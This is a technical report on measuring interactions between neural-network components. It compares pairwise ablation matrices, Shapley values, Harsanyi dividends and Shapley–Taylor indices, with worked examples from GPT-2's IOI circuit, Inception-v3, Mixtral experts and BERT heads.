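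Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the exact effect of a single connection in GPT-2 small varies widely across IOI prompts. They recommend the bootstrap, which resamples the prompts with replacement many times and repeats the analysis on each sample. For an ablation matrix, this needs no new forward passes if the researcher has saved the score of every run on every prompt. The bootstrap also shows how stable the ranking of pairs is, which separate intervals for each pair do not.

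Even if no two heads in GPT-2 small interacted, about 515 of the 10,296 intervals at the 95% level would exclude zero, and these would be false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of pairs, which here widens each interval from ±1.96 to about ±4.57 standard errors. Keeping the original width would take more than five times as many prompts. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs reported as interacting, is less strict. It suits a first screen, after which the researcher can measure the selected pairs again on fresh prompts. Remeasuring is useful even for real interactions, because the largest entries in a noisy matrix are usually overestimates.

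Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, also warns against adding prompts until a result looks convincing, which makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid. Researchers can instead fix the numbers of prompts and tests in advance, or use a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often they check it. The simplest confidence sequences are very wide. If the score lies between 0 and 1, an interaction term can range from −2 to 2, and after 1,000 prompts its interval would be about ±0.38, compared with ±0.17 for the matching interval with a fixed sample size. Both rely on worst-case bounds. In Asiaee's experiments, versions that adapt to the observed variance reduce the sampling required by a factor of 10 to 30.

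### From pairs to larger sets

Knowing every single effect and every pairwise term is still not enough to predict what happens when a researcher ablates three components or more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for the remainder. With the sign convention used here, it reads

joint damage = sum of single effects − sum of pairwise terms + sum of three-way terms − sum of four-way terms + …

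The sums cover all subsets of the ablated set. The term for a subset T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^|R| v(N without R), summed over all subsets R of T, including the empty set.

For a pair, this is the usual four-score formula. For three components, it is the intact score, minus the three scores with one component ablated, plus the three with two ablated, minus the score with all three ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the opposite sign for pairwise terms but the same sign for three-way terms.

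The proof is by counting how often each score appears when every term is written out in full. The score for a partly ablated set appears once for every subset that contains it, with alternating signs. If the set is k components short of the full one, its coefficients sum to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero. Only the intact score and the fully ablated score are left, and their difference is the joint damage.

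Because the theorem is an identity, it holds for any network and any replacement value, but it does not imply that the higher-order terms are small. The 26 IOI heads have 26 single effects, 325 pairwise terms and 67,108,512 terms for groups of three or more heads.

Researchers have measured a few of these larger terms directly. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated features, which are directions in the model's activations identified by a second network, and measured the change in features of a later layer. For eight triples of features, Kendiukhov ran all seven possible ablations (each feature alone, each pair, and all three together). The joint effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 for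 triples.

Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens with the order of the interaction. (This report calls these sets complementary, since joint damage is below the sum.) But the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of single effects would fall for triples even without three-way interactions, because a triple contains three pairs. If each feature has a single effect of 1, a pair has a joint effect of 1.48 and an interaction term of 0.52. With pairwise terms alone, a triple would have a joint effect of 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, or 0.48 of the sum. The measured ratio is higher, at 0.59, so the three-way term offsets part of the pairwise terms.

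### The IOI circuit in pairs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each S-inhibition head with each of the nine heads that feed it a signal, and with the two negative name movers. They ran 1,000 prompts and took each replacement from a matched prompt with three unrelated names. With the sign converted, the entries are:

| Head | Class | Single effect | With 7.3 | With 7.9 | With 8.6 | With 8.10 |
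|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Previous-token | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.451 | 0.037 | 0.127 | 0.252 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 0.181 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | 0.172 | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 | 0.064 | 0.099 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 | 0.067 | 0.240 | 0.503 | 0.203 |
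| 5.8 | Induction | 0.106 | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.018 |
| 5.9 | Induction | 0.380 | 0.023 | 0.099 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
| 6.9 | Induction | 0.443 | 0.025 | 0.131 | 0.295 | 0.069 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 | −0.173 | −0.366 | −0.630 | −0.447 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.828 | −0.112 | −0.249 | −0.420 | −0.220 |

The 36 terms for the upstream heads are positive, as expected in a chain. Their 95% intervals all exclude zero, but are not corrected for the number of pairs. With a correction, the intervals for a few of the smallest terms might include zero, but chance could not plausibly produce 36 terms of the same sign.

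The largest of these terms is for heads 5.5 and 8.6, which have single effects of 1.082 and 1.214 and a joint damage of 1.793. Ablating 8.6 therefore reduces the effect of ablating 5.5 by 46%, presumably because the other S-inhibition heads still carry the rest of 5.5's signal. The term for heads 5.8 and 8.6 is only 0.087, but that is 82% of 5.8's single effect. Raw terms partly reflect the size of each head's single effect, so it helps to look at both the raw term and its share of the single effect.

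Head 5.8's row also shows why pairwise terms can mislead about larger sets. Its four terms sum to 0.223, more than twice its single effect. From these terms alone, we would predict that 5.8 harms the task once all four S-inhibition heads are removed. Higher-order terms probably cancel the excess, since the four heads partly share the same signal and the pairwise terms count the shared part more than once.

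The upstream heads interact differently with one another. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* reports results for all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 were redundant by as much as 0.226 in some contexts, and their largest complementary interaction in any context rounded to zero. Both heads carry information about the repeated name by separate routes, so either can partly replace the other, but both need the S-inhibition heads to pass that information on.

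To study the backup heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers together as one component. Head 10.2 is clearly redundant with this group, with an interaction term of −0.260, and heads 10.6 and 11.9 are less so, at −0.097 and −0.066. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 behave like name movers, but their terms are at most 0.02 in magnitude. Head 11.2 has the largest term, −0.596, and its effect changes sign. It lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model, which works against the right answer, and raises it by 0.24 after the name movers are ablated, as a backup head would.

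Most surprisingly, ablating all 26 heads in the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the network lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the larger set does less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. The interaction term between the two sets is +2.52.

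If the intact logit difference is 3.56, as Wang and colleagues measured on similar sentences, ablating every head would bring it to about −0.1, close to the zero expected from a model that can't tell which name to prefer. Ablating only the circuit would bring it to about −1.2, meaning the model would clearly prefer the wrong name. The remaining heads still process the real sentence, and without the circuit they favour the repeated name.

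### Redundancy that no pair reveals

Suppose the score is 1 as long as at least one of three components is intact. Ablating any one or two of them leaves the score at 1, so the effect of ablating each component alone is zero, and every entry in the matrix is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Three components that do nothing would have the same matrix, even though ablating all three of these reduces the score to 0.

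The matrix doesn't show this because it measures each pair with everything else intact, so C can always replace A and B. Ablating C first changes the term for A and B to 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In the theorem, the single effects and the pairwise terms are all zero, and the three-way term of +1 accounts for all the joint damage. The problem gets worse with more copies. With five interchangeable components, every term up to order four is zero.

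Head 11.2 may be a partial example. Its interaction term with name mover 9.9 alone is −0.008 ± 0.011, indistinguishable from zero, but its term with all three name movers is −0.596. The difference could come from higher-order terms or from 11.2's pairwise terms with the other two name movers, 9.6 and 10.0.

The matrix can also make an effect that needs three components at once look like a set of pairwise relationships. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* analyses a model that reports whether the number of ones among three bits is odd. Replacing any one bit with a random value reduces the model to guessing, and replacing more does no further damage. If the score is the negative of the average squared error, it falls from 0 to −1/2 in every case. Every pair then has an entry of +1/2, even though no two bits carry any information about the answer without the third.

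### A cheaper check on whole groups

MacLeod and colleagues suggest a quick test for researchers who can't measure every interaction. They ablate a group of components together and compare the joint damage with the sum of the components' single effects. For a group of 11 heads, this takes 13 runs, compared with 67 for the pairwise matrix and 2,048 for every combination. The test also detects the interaction among the three interchangeable components, whose single effects sum to 0 while their joint damage is 1.

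Gong and colleagues made this comparison for the IOI name movers and backups, using zero ablation:

| Group | Sum of single effects | Joint damage | Sum minus joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | +0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | −0.63 |

Each class looks almost additive by itself, and the redundancy shows up only when both are ablated together. If we treat the classes as two large components, their interaction term is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72. The small positive differences within the classes bring the total to −0.63. This suggests following up a mismatch by splitting the group in two, computing the four-score term between the halves, and splitting again wherever the discrepancy is largest, which avoids measuring every pair. Gong and colleagues also ablated a random set of 11 heads and found it roughly additive, which makes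 it less likely that ablating that many heads at once was enough to cause the mismatch.

A match is harder to interpret. As MacLeod and colleagues point out, the group may have no interactions, or its interactions may cancel. For example, suppose a network's score is the sum of the scores of the chain and the backup pair, two of the four tiny networks described earlier. The four single effects (1, 1, 0 and 0) sum to 2, and the joint damage is also 1 + 1 = 2, even though one pair has an interaction term of +1 and the other a term of −1. The near-match for the three name movers could hide similar cancellation. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, pairs of name movers are complementary in some contexts and redundant in others, with average peaks of 0.272 and 0.165.

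Choosing groups by function can miss interactions too. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by knocking out random subsets of it and then whole classes of heads. They found no serious gap between the circuit and the full model in either test. The large gaps described earlier appeared only when they chose the heads to knock out greedily, one at a time. Most of the resulting sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

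## Shapley values for single neurons, heads and layers

A pairwise ablation matrix covers only one context, with every other component intact. The Shapley value averages a component's contribution across every context, from the fully ablated network to the intact one.

### Two ways to write the average

Start with all n components ablated and restore them one at a time in a random order. When component i comes back, the score changes by some amount. The Shapley value φ_i is the average of that change over all n! orderings:

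φ_i = average over orderings of [v(P with i) − v(P)],

where P is the set of components restored before i. Many orderings share the same P, because it makes no difference how the components before i are arranged, or the ones after it. Grouping these orderings gives a weighted sum over subsets:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all contexts S that leave out i.

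The weight is the share of orderings in which exactly the components in S come before i. With three components, the empty context has weight 1/3, each context with one other component has 1/6, and the context with both others has 1/3. If any one of the three is enough for a score of 1, only the first one restored raises the score. Each then has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though all single effects and pairwise terms are zero.

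The contexts of each size have a combined weight of 1/n in the average. The single effect uses the one context with everything else intact, so it has a weight of only 1/n.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for each of the 2^n subsets of the n components, which is easy for a handful of components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the effect of one attention head among its query, key and value channels (the query and key decide where the head attends, and the value is what it copies from there). Each channel comes from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, so eight runs per head are enough. For whole networks, researchers instead estimate the values by sampling orderings of the components.

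### The four axioms

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Shapley value is the only way of assigning credit that satisfies the following four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | What it means for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values sum to v(N) − v(∅) | The components share the whole gap between the intact and the fully ablated network, with nothing left over |
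| Symmetry | Two components that add the same amount to every context without them get equal values | Two interchangeable heads get equal credit |
| Null player | A component that adds nothing in any context gets zero | A neuron whose parameters are all zero gets no credit |
| Additivity | If one score is the sum of two others, so are its Shapley values | A head's value for the average logit difference is the average of its values on the individual prompts |

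Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅), the intact network's score minus the fully ablated network's score. This property, called efficiency, is often stated as if the sum were v(N), which is true only when the fully ablated network scores zero. Fakhar and Hilgetag, who call the property "additivity", treat a Shapley value of 80 as about 23% of their network's score of 337. If the intact network gets 90% right on a two-choice test and the fully ablated one guesses, the values sum to 40 percentage points rather than 90.

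The null player axiom doesn't apply to a dormant backup, because the backup contributes in some contexts. Whether a component is a null player also depends on the replacement value. A component whose output is constant is a null player under mean ablation, but may not be one under zero ablation.

Additivity means that a component's Shapley values for separate scores add up to its value for the sum of those scores. It does not imply that the effects of two heads add up. Ghorbani and Zou suggest using this property when several hospitals can't share patient data. Each hospital could compute a neuron's value on its own patients, and someone else could add the results.

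The proof that only Shapley values satisfy the axioms begins with a simple score, which is 1 if every component in some set R is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside R never add anything, so they get zero. Components inside R are interchangeable, so they get equal values, and efficiency makes each value 1/|R|. Any score is a constant plus a weighted sum of these simple scores (the weights are called Harsanyi dividends), so additivity determines the values for every other score.

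### Why a chain and a backup get the same values

In the two-component chain, the first component restored adds 0 and the second adds 1. In the backup pair, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each component comes first in half the orderings, so all four Shapley values are 1/2. Two independent components that each add 1/2 would have the same values.

Each Shapley value therefore includes a share of the component's interactions with other components, but it doesn't show how large that share is or whether it comes from dependence or redundancy. A component with a Shapley value of 0 can also still affect the output. In the exclusive-or network, each component adds 1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of 0, the same as components that do nothing.

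Comparing the Shapley value with the single effect recovers the difference. With two components,

single effect of A − φ_A = [v(A, B) − v(B)] − ½[v(A, B) − v(B) + v(A) − v(∅)]
= ½[v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)],

which is half the interaction term. For the four tiny networks from the start, this gives:

| Case | A adds if first | A adds if second (single effect) | Shapley value of A | Single effect − Shapley value | Interaction term |
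|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 | +1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

With more components, if all interactions are pairwise, the difference is half the sum of i's interaction terms with every other component. A head that forms a chain with one head and a backup pair with another could have a difference of zero because the two terms cancel. A large difference shows that a component interacts with something, but identifying what it interacts with requires measuring pairs or larger sets. For the three interchangeable components, the difference is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, so it detects redundancy that the pairwise matrix misses.

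### Neurons

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on ImageNet as the score and replaced each ablated filter's output with its mean. Of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, very few had large Shapley values. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters left it unchanged.

The random comparison is easy to beat because nearly all the filters have values close to zero, so a comparison with other ranking methods is more useful. Removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value was enough to reduce accuracy to chance, while ranking by neuron conductance, a method based on derivatives, required removing about twice as many. Ghorbani and Zou also computed values for recognising individual object classes, such as zebras, excluding filters that mattered for overall accuracy. Removing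 the top 40 filters for a class badly damaged recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. In the four classes they show, Shapley rankings did this more effectively than rankings by single effect.

The method works with any score, and negative values can be as useful as positive ones. In a network that classifies faces by gender, each filter's Shapley value measured its contribution to accuracy on a balanced set of faces. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy across the whole set from 84.9% to 91.7%.

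Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that make Inception-v3 easy to fool with small changes to an image. Their score was the attack's success rate minus accuracy on normal images. Removing the top 16 filters reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and accuracy on normal images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the change could still design a new attack against the modified network.

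Training affects how concentrated the values are. Ghorbani and Zou retrained the face network with dropout, which switches off random filters during training and so encourages redundancy. More filters then had values close to zero, and removing almost half of the filters, starting with the lowest-valued, did little damage to performance. Removing just the 30 highest-valued filters still destroyed it.

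Later, Dixit and colleagues studied networks with 200 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%. In networks trained without the penalty and with about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, the size of a neuron's weights was almost uncorrelated with its Shapley value.

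More recently, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the values to rank neurons in networks that learn one task after another, so that each task can keep its most valuable neurons within a fixed budget. The ranking doesn't show whether two neurons with equal values are both necessary, as in the chain, or whether one is enough, as in the backup.

### Layers and experts

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, treated each attention block and MLP block as a component. They estimated Shapley values for three models on six question-answering tasks, then removed blocks one at a time as a check. One of the models, Mixtral 8x7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP block with eight smaller networks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token.

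| Model | Share of total Shapley value held by top three blocks | Average accuracy drop, one top block removed | Average accuracy drop, one other block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

The most important blocks were all near the input, including the first attention block in every model. In the Llama models, removing one of them usually reduced performance to random guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these blocks prepare the input for later blocks, while the other blocks partly overlap in function.

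The agreement between the two measurements is weaker evidence than it looks. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues removed at most four blocks at once, always neighbouring ones. Their estimates therefore average over nearly intact networks and are much closer to single effects than true Shapley values are. They acknowledge that this inflates the values but say the ranking remains accurate. However, the ranking can change too. Suppose either of two components is enough to earn 1 point on a task, and a third independently adds 0.3. Their Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, but their single effects are 0, 0 and 0.3, so the third component moves from last place to first.

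Dixit and colleagues estimated Shapley values for each of Mixtral's 256 experts, using arithmetic, language identification and questions about capital cities. One expert in the second layer stood out on every kind of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. Zhang and colleagues list the same layer's expert block among Mixtral's three most important, so most of its importance may come from a single expert.

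Dixit and colleagues then tested whether values from the arithmetic tasks predicted performance on grade-school maths problems, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly, but removing the bottom five lowered it by an average of 4%. Removing the bottom 70 lowered it by 14%, about as much as removing one of the top experts. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking carried over to the new task, but adding up the experts' values would not have predicted the effect of removing a group.

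Layer values can also guide pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, deleted 70% of a model's weights but took fewer from layers with high values. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Pruning LLaMA-7B with the SparseGPT method gave a perplexity of 18.42 when all layers were pruned equally and 15.10 with the Shapley-based allocation, still far above the unpruned model's 5.68.

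### Attention heads

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2025) asked whether related grammatical rules depend on the same heads in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 144 heads each. They used 67 grammatical constructions, including subject-verb agreement, and trained each model with small added modules to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. They used accuracy on this task as the score and set ablated heads to zero.

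This gave 144 Shapley values for each construction. Fekete and Bjerva sorted the constructions into ten clusters by how similar their values were. Six clusters largely matched between the two models, and many grouped constructions that linguists already consider related. For example, one cluster consisted mostly of rules about where words like "ever" can appear.

To test the clusters, Fekete and Bjerva ablated the top 10 heads for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. For three of the six shared clusters in BERT, accuracy fell significantly more inside the cluster than outside it. Only two of 125 random clusters showed such a difference. For the other three shared clusters, the relevant knowledge may be spread across more heads, or the clusters may not correspond to distinct abilities. BERT also put 25 of the 67 constructions into one large mixed cluster, so the evidence for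 separate grammatical subnetworks is partial. Fekete and Bjerva also acknowledge that zeroing the heads may itself cause some of the accuracy loss.

Later studies of heads use different scores, which changes what the Shapley values mean. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) trained a separate classifier on a language model's activations and computed Shapley values for how much heads and neurons helped the classifier. These values show where a classifier can find information about stereotypes. The language model may not use that information, so the study also zeroed the selected neurons in the model.

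*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores a set of heads by the joint entropy of their attention instead of by ablation. Joint entropy measures how varied the combinations of tokens they attend to are. Bouchaffra approximates a head's Shapley value as its own entropy plus half the sum of its pairwise interaction terms. Two heads that attend to the same tokens should have a negative interaction term, because their joint entropy is less than the sum of their separate entropies. Bouchaffra's formula makes the term positive, so duplicating other heads raises a head's rank when it should lower it. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% of GPT-2's heads still did less harm than removing random ones (perplexity rose from 28.4 to 33.4, against about 38.0). When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better.

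### A small network with every part lesioned

Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network is small enough that they could trace why cutting neuron 0's self-loop did more damage than silencing the whole neuron. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and the self-loop keeps its activity low. Without the loop, input from neuron −4 drives neuron 0 so strongly that the player freezes. Cutting that input as well restores normal play.

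If normal play scores 1 and freezing scores 0, the network scores 1 except when the loop is cut and the input is intact.

| Connection | Adds if first | Adds if second (single effect) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-loop on neuron 0 | 0 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Input from neuron −4 | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |

The interaction term is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1. This simplified version reproduces the signs that Fakhar and Hilgetag measured. The self-loop had a high positive Shapley value and the input had the only large negative one, although cutting the input alone had no particular effect. Here the Shapley value is more informative than the single cut because it shows that the input can do harm. But the values alone don't show that the harm depends on the loop. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that through a separate analysis of pairs, in which these two connections had the strongest positive interaction in the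 network.

They also compared the rankings with how much each lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. These changes agreed with the single-lesion effects but not with the Shapley values. A researcher who used the correlation changes to check the single-lesion ranking would have become more confident in it, even though it missed neuron 0.

Follow-up work extended the method from one overall score to detailed outputs. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) computed a value for each neuron at every time step in a network that predicts a chaotic signal. The neurons' values summed to the network's output, as the efficiency property requires. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, but its contribution was large because later processing amplified it. Dixit and colleagues applied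 the same approach to every pixel of the images produced by a face-generating network. When they removed a group of filters that contributed to teeth, the network produced convincing closed-mouth smiles.

### Most of the average comes from damaged networks

The main objection to Shapley values is that they mostly reflect a component's effect in damaged networks that nobody would use. They give equal weight to every possible number of other intact components, so half the average comes from networks in which fewer than half of the other components are intact. The case where all the others are intact gets only 0.7% of the weight for 144 heads, and 0.006% for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3.

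Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break the network. They therefore treat more than 90% of the contributions in each ordering as zero without measuring them. In their case, the broken networks mostly shrink the average instead of distorting it, so a filter's value is roughly a tenth of what it adds, on average, to networks missing up to 10% of their filters.

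A component's contribution can also change sign in a damaged network. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is removed. If we treat the circuit and the outside heads as two components, the Shapley value of the outside heads is the average of these effects, (1.44 − 1.08)/2 = 0.18, which makes them look nearly irrelevant.

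Researchers who apply the method to large models often avoid evaluating heavily damaged networks. Sun and colleagues call many combinations of layers "useless and meaningless", such as keeping only the first and last of eight, so they vary only the layers in a small window around the one being measured and keep the rest intact. Fekete and Bjerva stop sampling an ordering once fewer than half the heads remain. These choices are sensible, but they change what is measured. With a window of one layer, the value would equal the single effect. Values from larger windows generally don't sum to v(N) − v(∅), and they miss redundancy between layers that never share a window.

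The standard defence of Shapley values is that they are the only fair way to divide the whole score. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) justifies the method this way, citing its symmetric and complete distribution of credit. Single effects don't add up to the whole score, since they sum to 2 in the chain and 0 in the backup pair, while the total is 1 in both. Shapley values also include effects measured in damaged networks, where backups become visible.

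This defence works when the goal is to divide credit, but the division depends on what counts as a component. In the chain, A has a value of 1/2. If we count B as two neurons, both necessary, A's value falls to 1/3, although the network hasn't changed. The axioms don't determine whether to divide a network into layers, heads or neurons. If the goal is instead to predict what happens when someone removes a component from a working model, the single effect measures that directly.

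### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Averaging is also a poor way to decide whether a component is redundant, because a redundant component can have a high Shapley value. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) propose replacing the average over contexts with the minimum. They developed the method to select input variables for statistical models, but also describe how it could apply to attention heads and circuits.

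In one example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so all three variables look useful. But X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known, and their minimum contributions are 0. The minimum for X₃ is 1, so the method keeps only X₃.

This works under a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity: if a component adds nothing in some context, it also adds nothing in every larger context. When this holds and contributions are never negative, the minimum is zero exactly when the component adds nothing to the full set, which in a network means that its single effect is zero. The advantage over measuring the single effect directly is statistical. In simulations with 20 variables, their method selected more consistent sets of variables than a leave-one-out method did. On a mostly linear model, the average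 overlap between sets selected in different runs was 0.98 for their method and 0.71 for leave-one-out.

Trained networks can easily violate the condition. In the two-component chain, A adds nothing when B is missing but adds 1 when B is present. Its minimum contribution is therefore 0, the same as for a component of the backup pair, even though ablating A destroys performance. Zheng and Raskutti warn that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions and changes in how a circuit works under ablation may all cause violations.

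This problem is worse when the network is heavily damaged. Once Inception-v3 has lost enough filters to stop working, restoring any one of them usually adds nothing, so even the most important filters would have a minimum of about zero or below. The minimum would be useful for networks only if it were taken over contexts in which the network still works.

A researcher who has already sampled contributions to estimate Shapley values can find the minimum within such a range without extra sampling. Plotting each component's contributions against the number of intact components would show more than either summary. In the chain, A's contribution rises from 0 to 1 when B is restored, and in the backup pair it falls from 1 to 0.

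## Harsanyi, Shapley and Shapley–Taylor interaction indices compared

A component's Shapley value includes its interactions but doesn't show which partners they involve. Interaction indices apply the same kind of averaging to pairs, combining a pair's interaction term across many contexts into one number. The pairwise ablation matrix is the special case with a single context, in which everything else is intact. The pair indices differ only in how much weight they give each context, but this can make one index positive and another negative for the same pair in the same network.

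### The same term with different weights

Let Δ(T) be the interaction term for i and j in context T, t the number of components in T, and n the total number of components, so t runs from 0 to n − 2.

| Measure | Value for the pair | Total weight on contexts of size t |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | Δ(∅) | 1 if t = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Pairwise ablation matrix | Δ(N without i and j) | 1 if t = n − 2, otherwise 0 |
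| Shapley interaction index | Σ [t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] Δ(T) | 1/(n − 1) |
| Shapley–Taylor index (order two) | Σ [2 t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] Δ(T) | 2(n − 1 − t) / [n(n − 1)] |

The sums run over all contexts, and the weights in each row add up to 1. With only two components, the only context is the empty one, so all four measures agree.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes both averages in terms of random orderings. For the Shapley interaction index, i and j are joined into a single item, the resulting n − 1 items are shuffled, and the context is whatever comes before the joined pair. Every context size is equally likely. For the Shapley–Taylor index, all n components are shuffled separately, and the context is whatever comes before both i and j. This context is usually smaller because it stops at whichever of the two comes first.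 On average it contains a third of the other components, compared with half for the Shapley interaction index.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the Shapley interaction index gives 0.7% of its weight to the context in which every other head is intact, and the Shapley–Taylor index gives it 0.01%. The main objection to Shapley values, that they mostly describe damaged networks, therefore applies to both indices, and more strongly to Shapley–Taylor.

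### Two games with three components

Two small games (game theory's term for sets of scores) show how much the measures can differ. In the all-needed game, the score is 1 if A, B and C are all intact and 0 otherwise. In the any-one game, the score is 1 if at least one of them is intact and 0 otherwise. All pairs are alike in each game, so only the pair A and B needs to be worked out.

In the all-needed game, the interaction term is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 when C is ablated and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when C is intact. In the any-one game, the earlier example of three interchangeable components, the term is −1 when C is ablated and 0 when C is intact. With three components, the Shapley interaction index gives each of these two contexts a weight of 1/2, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives 2/3 to the context with C ablated and 1/3 to the context with C intact.

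| Measure for any pair | All-needed game | Any-one game |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ablation matrix | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = +1/2 | ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index (order two) | ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 = +1/3 | ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 0 = −2/3 |
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | −1 |

The ablation matrix misses the redundancy in the any-one game. The Harsanyi dividend detects that redundancy but misses the dependence in the all-needed game, because A and B achieve nothing without C. Both averages detect the interaction in each game, but they don't show which contexts produce it. For example, a pair whose interaction term was +1/2 in every context would have the same Shapley interaction index as a pair in the all-needed game.

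### Harsanyi dividends for larger sets

The Harsanyi dividend for a set S of any size is

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |R|) v(R), summed over all subsets R of S, including the empty set.

For a single component i, the Harsanyi dividend is v(i) − v(∅), the component's contribution when all others are ablated. The dividends of all non-empty subsets of S add up to v(S) − v(∅), so adding v(∅) to their sum recovers the score v(S).

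| Set | Dividend in the all-needed game | Dividend in the any-one game |
|---|---|---|
| Each single component | 0 | 1 |
| Each pair | 0 | −1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 |

The all-needed game has one non-zero dividend, which matches how one would describe the game in words. The any-one game has seven. Each single component has a dividend of 1, the pair dividends subtract the double counting, and the triple dividend adds back the excess subtracted by the pairs.

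This asymmetry arises because dividends start from the fully ablated network and add components. The joint-damage theorem of Vaidyanathan and colleagues starts from the intact network and removes them, which reverses the pattern. The any-one game then has a single non-zero term, the three-way one, while the all-needed game has seven (three single effects, three pairwise terms and one three-way term, all equal to 1). Neither approach is more correct, but dividends give fewer non-zero terms when every component must be present, and the theorem gives fewer when any one is enough.

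*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) uses an identity that connects dividends to the other measures. The interaction term for i and j in context T equals the sum of the dividends of every set made up of i, j and any subset of T. For A and B in the any-one game, with C intact, this sum is −1 + 1 = 0. An entry in the ablation matrix is therefore the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain the pair. In GPT-2 small there are 2^142 such sets, so an entry near zero could result from a great deal of cancellation.

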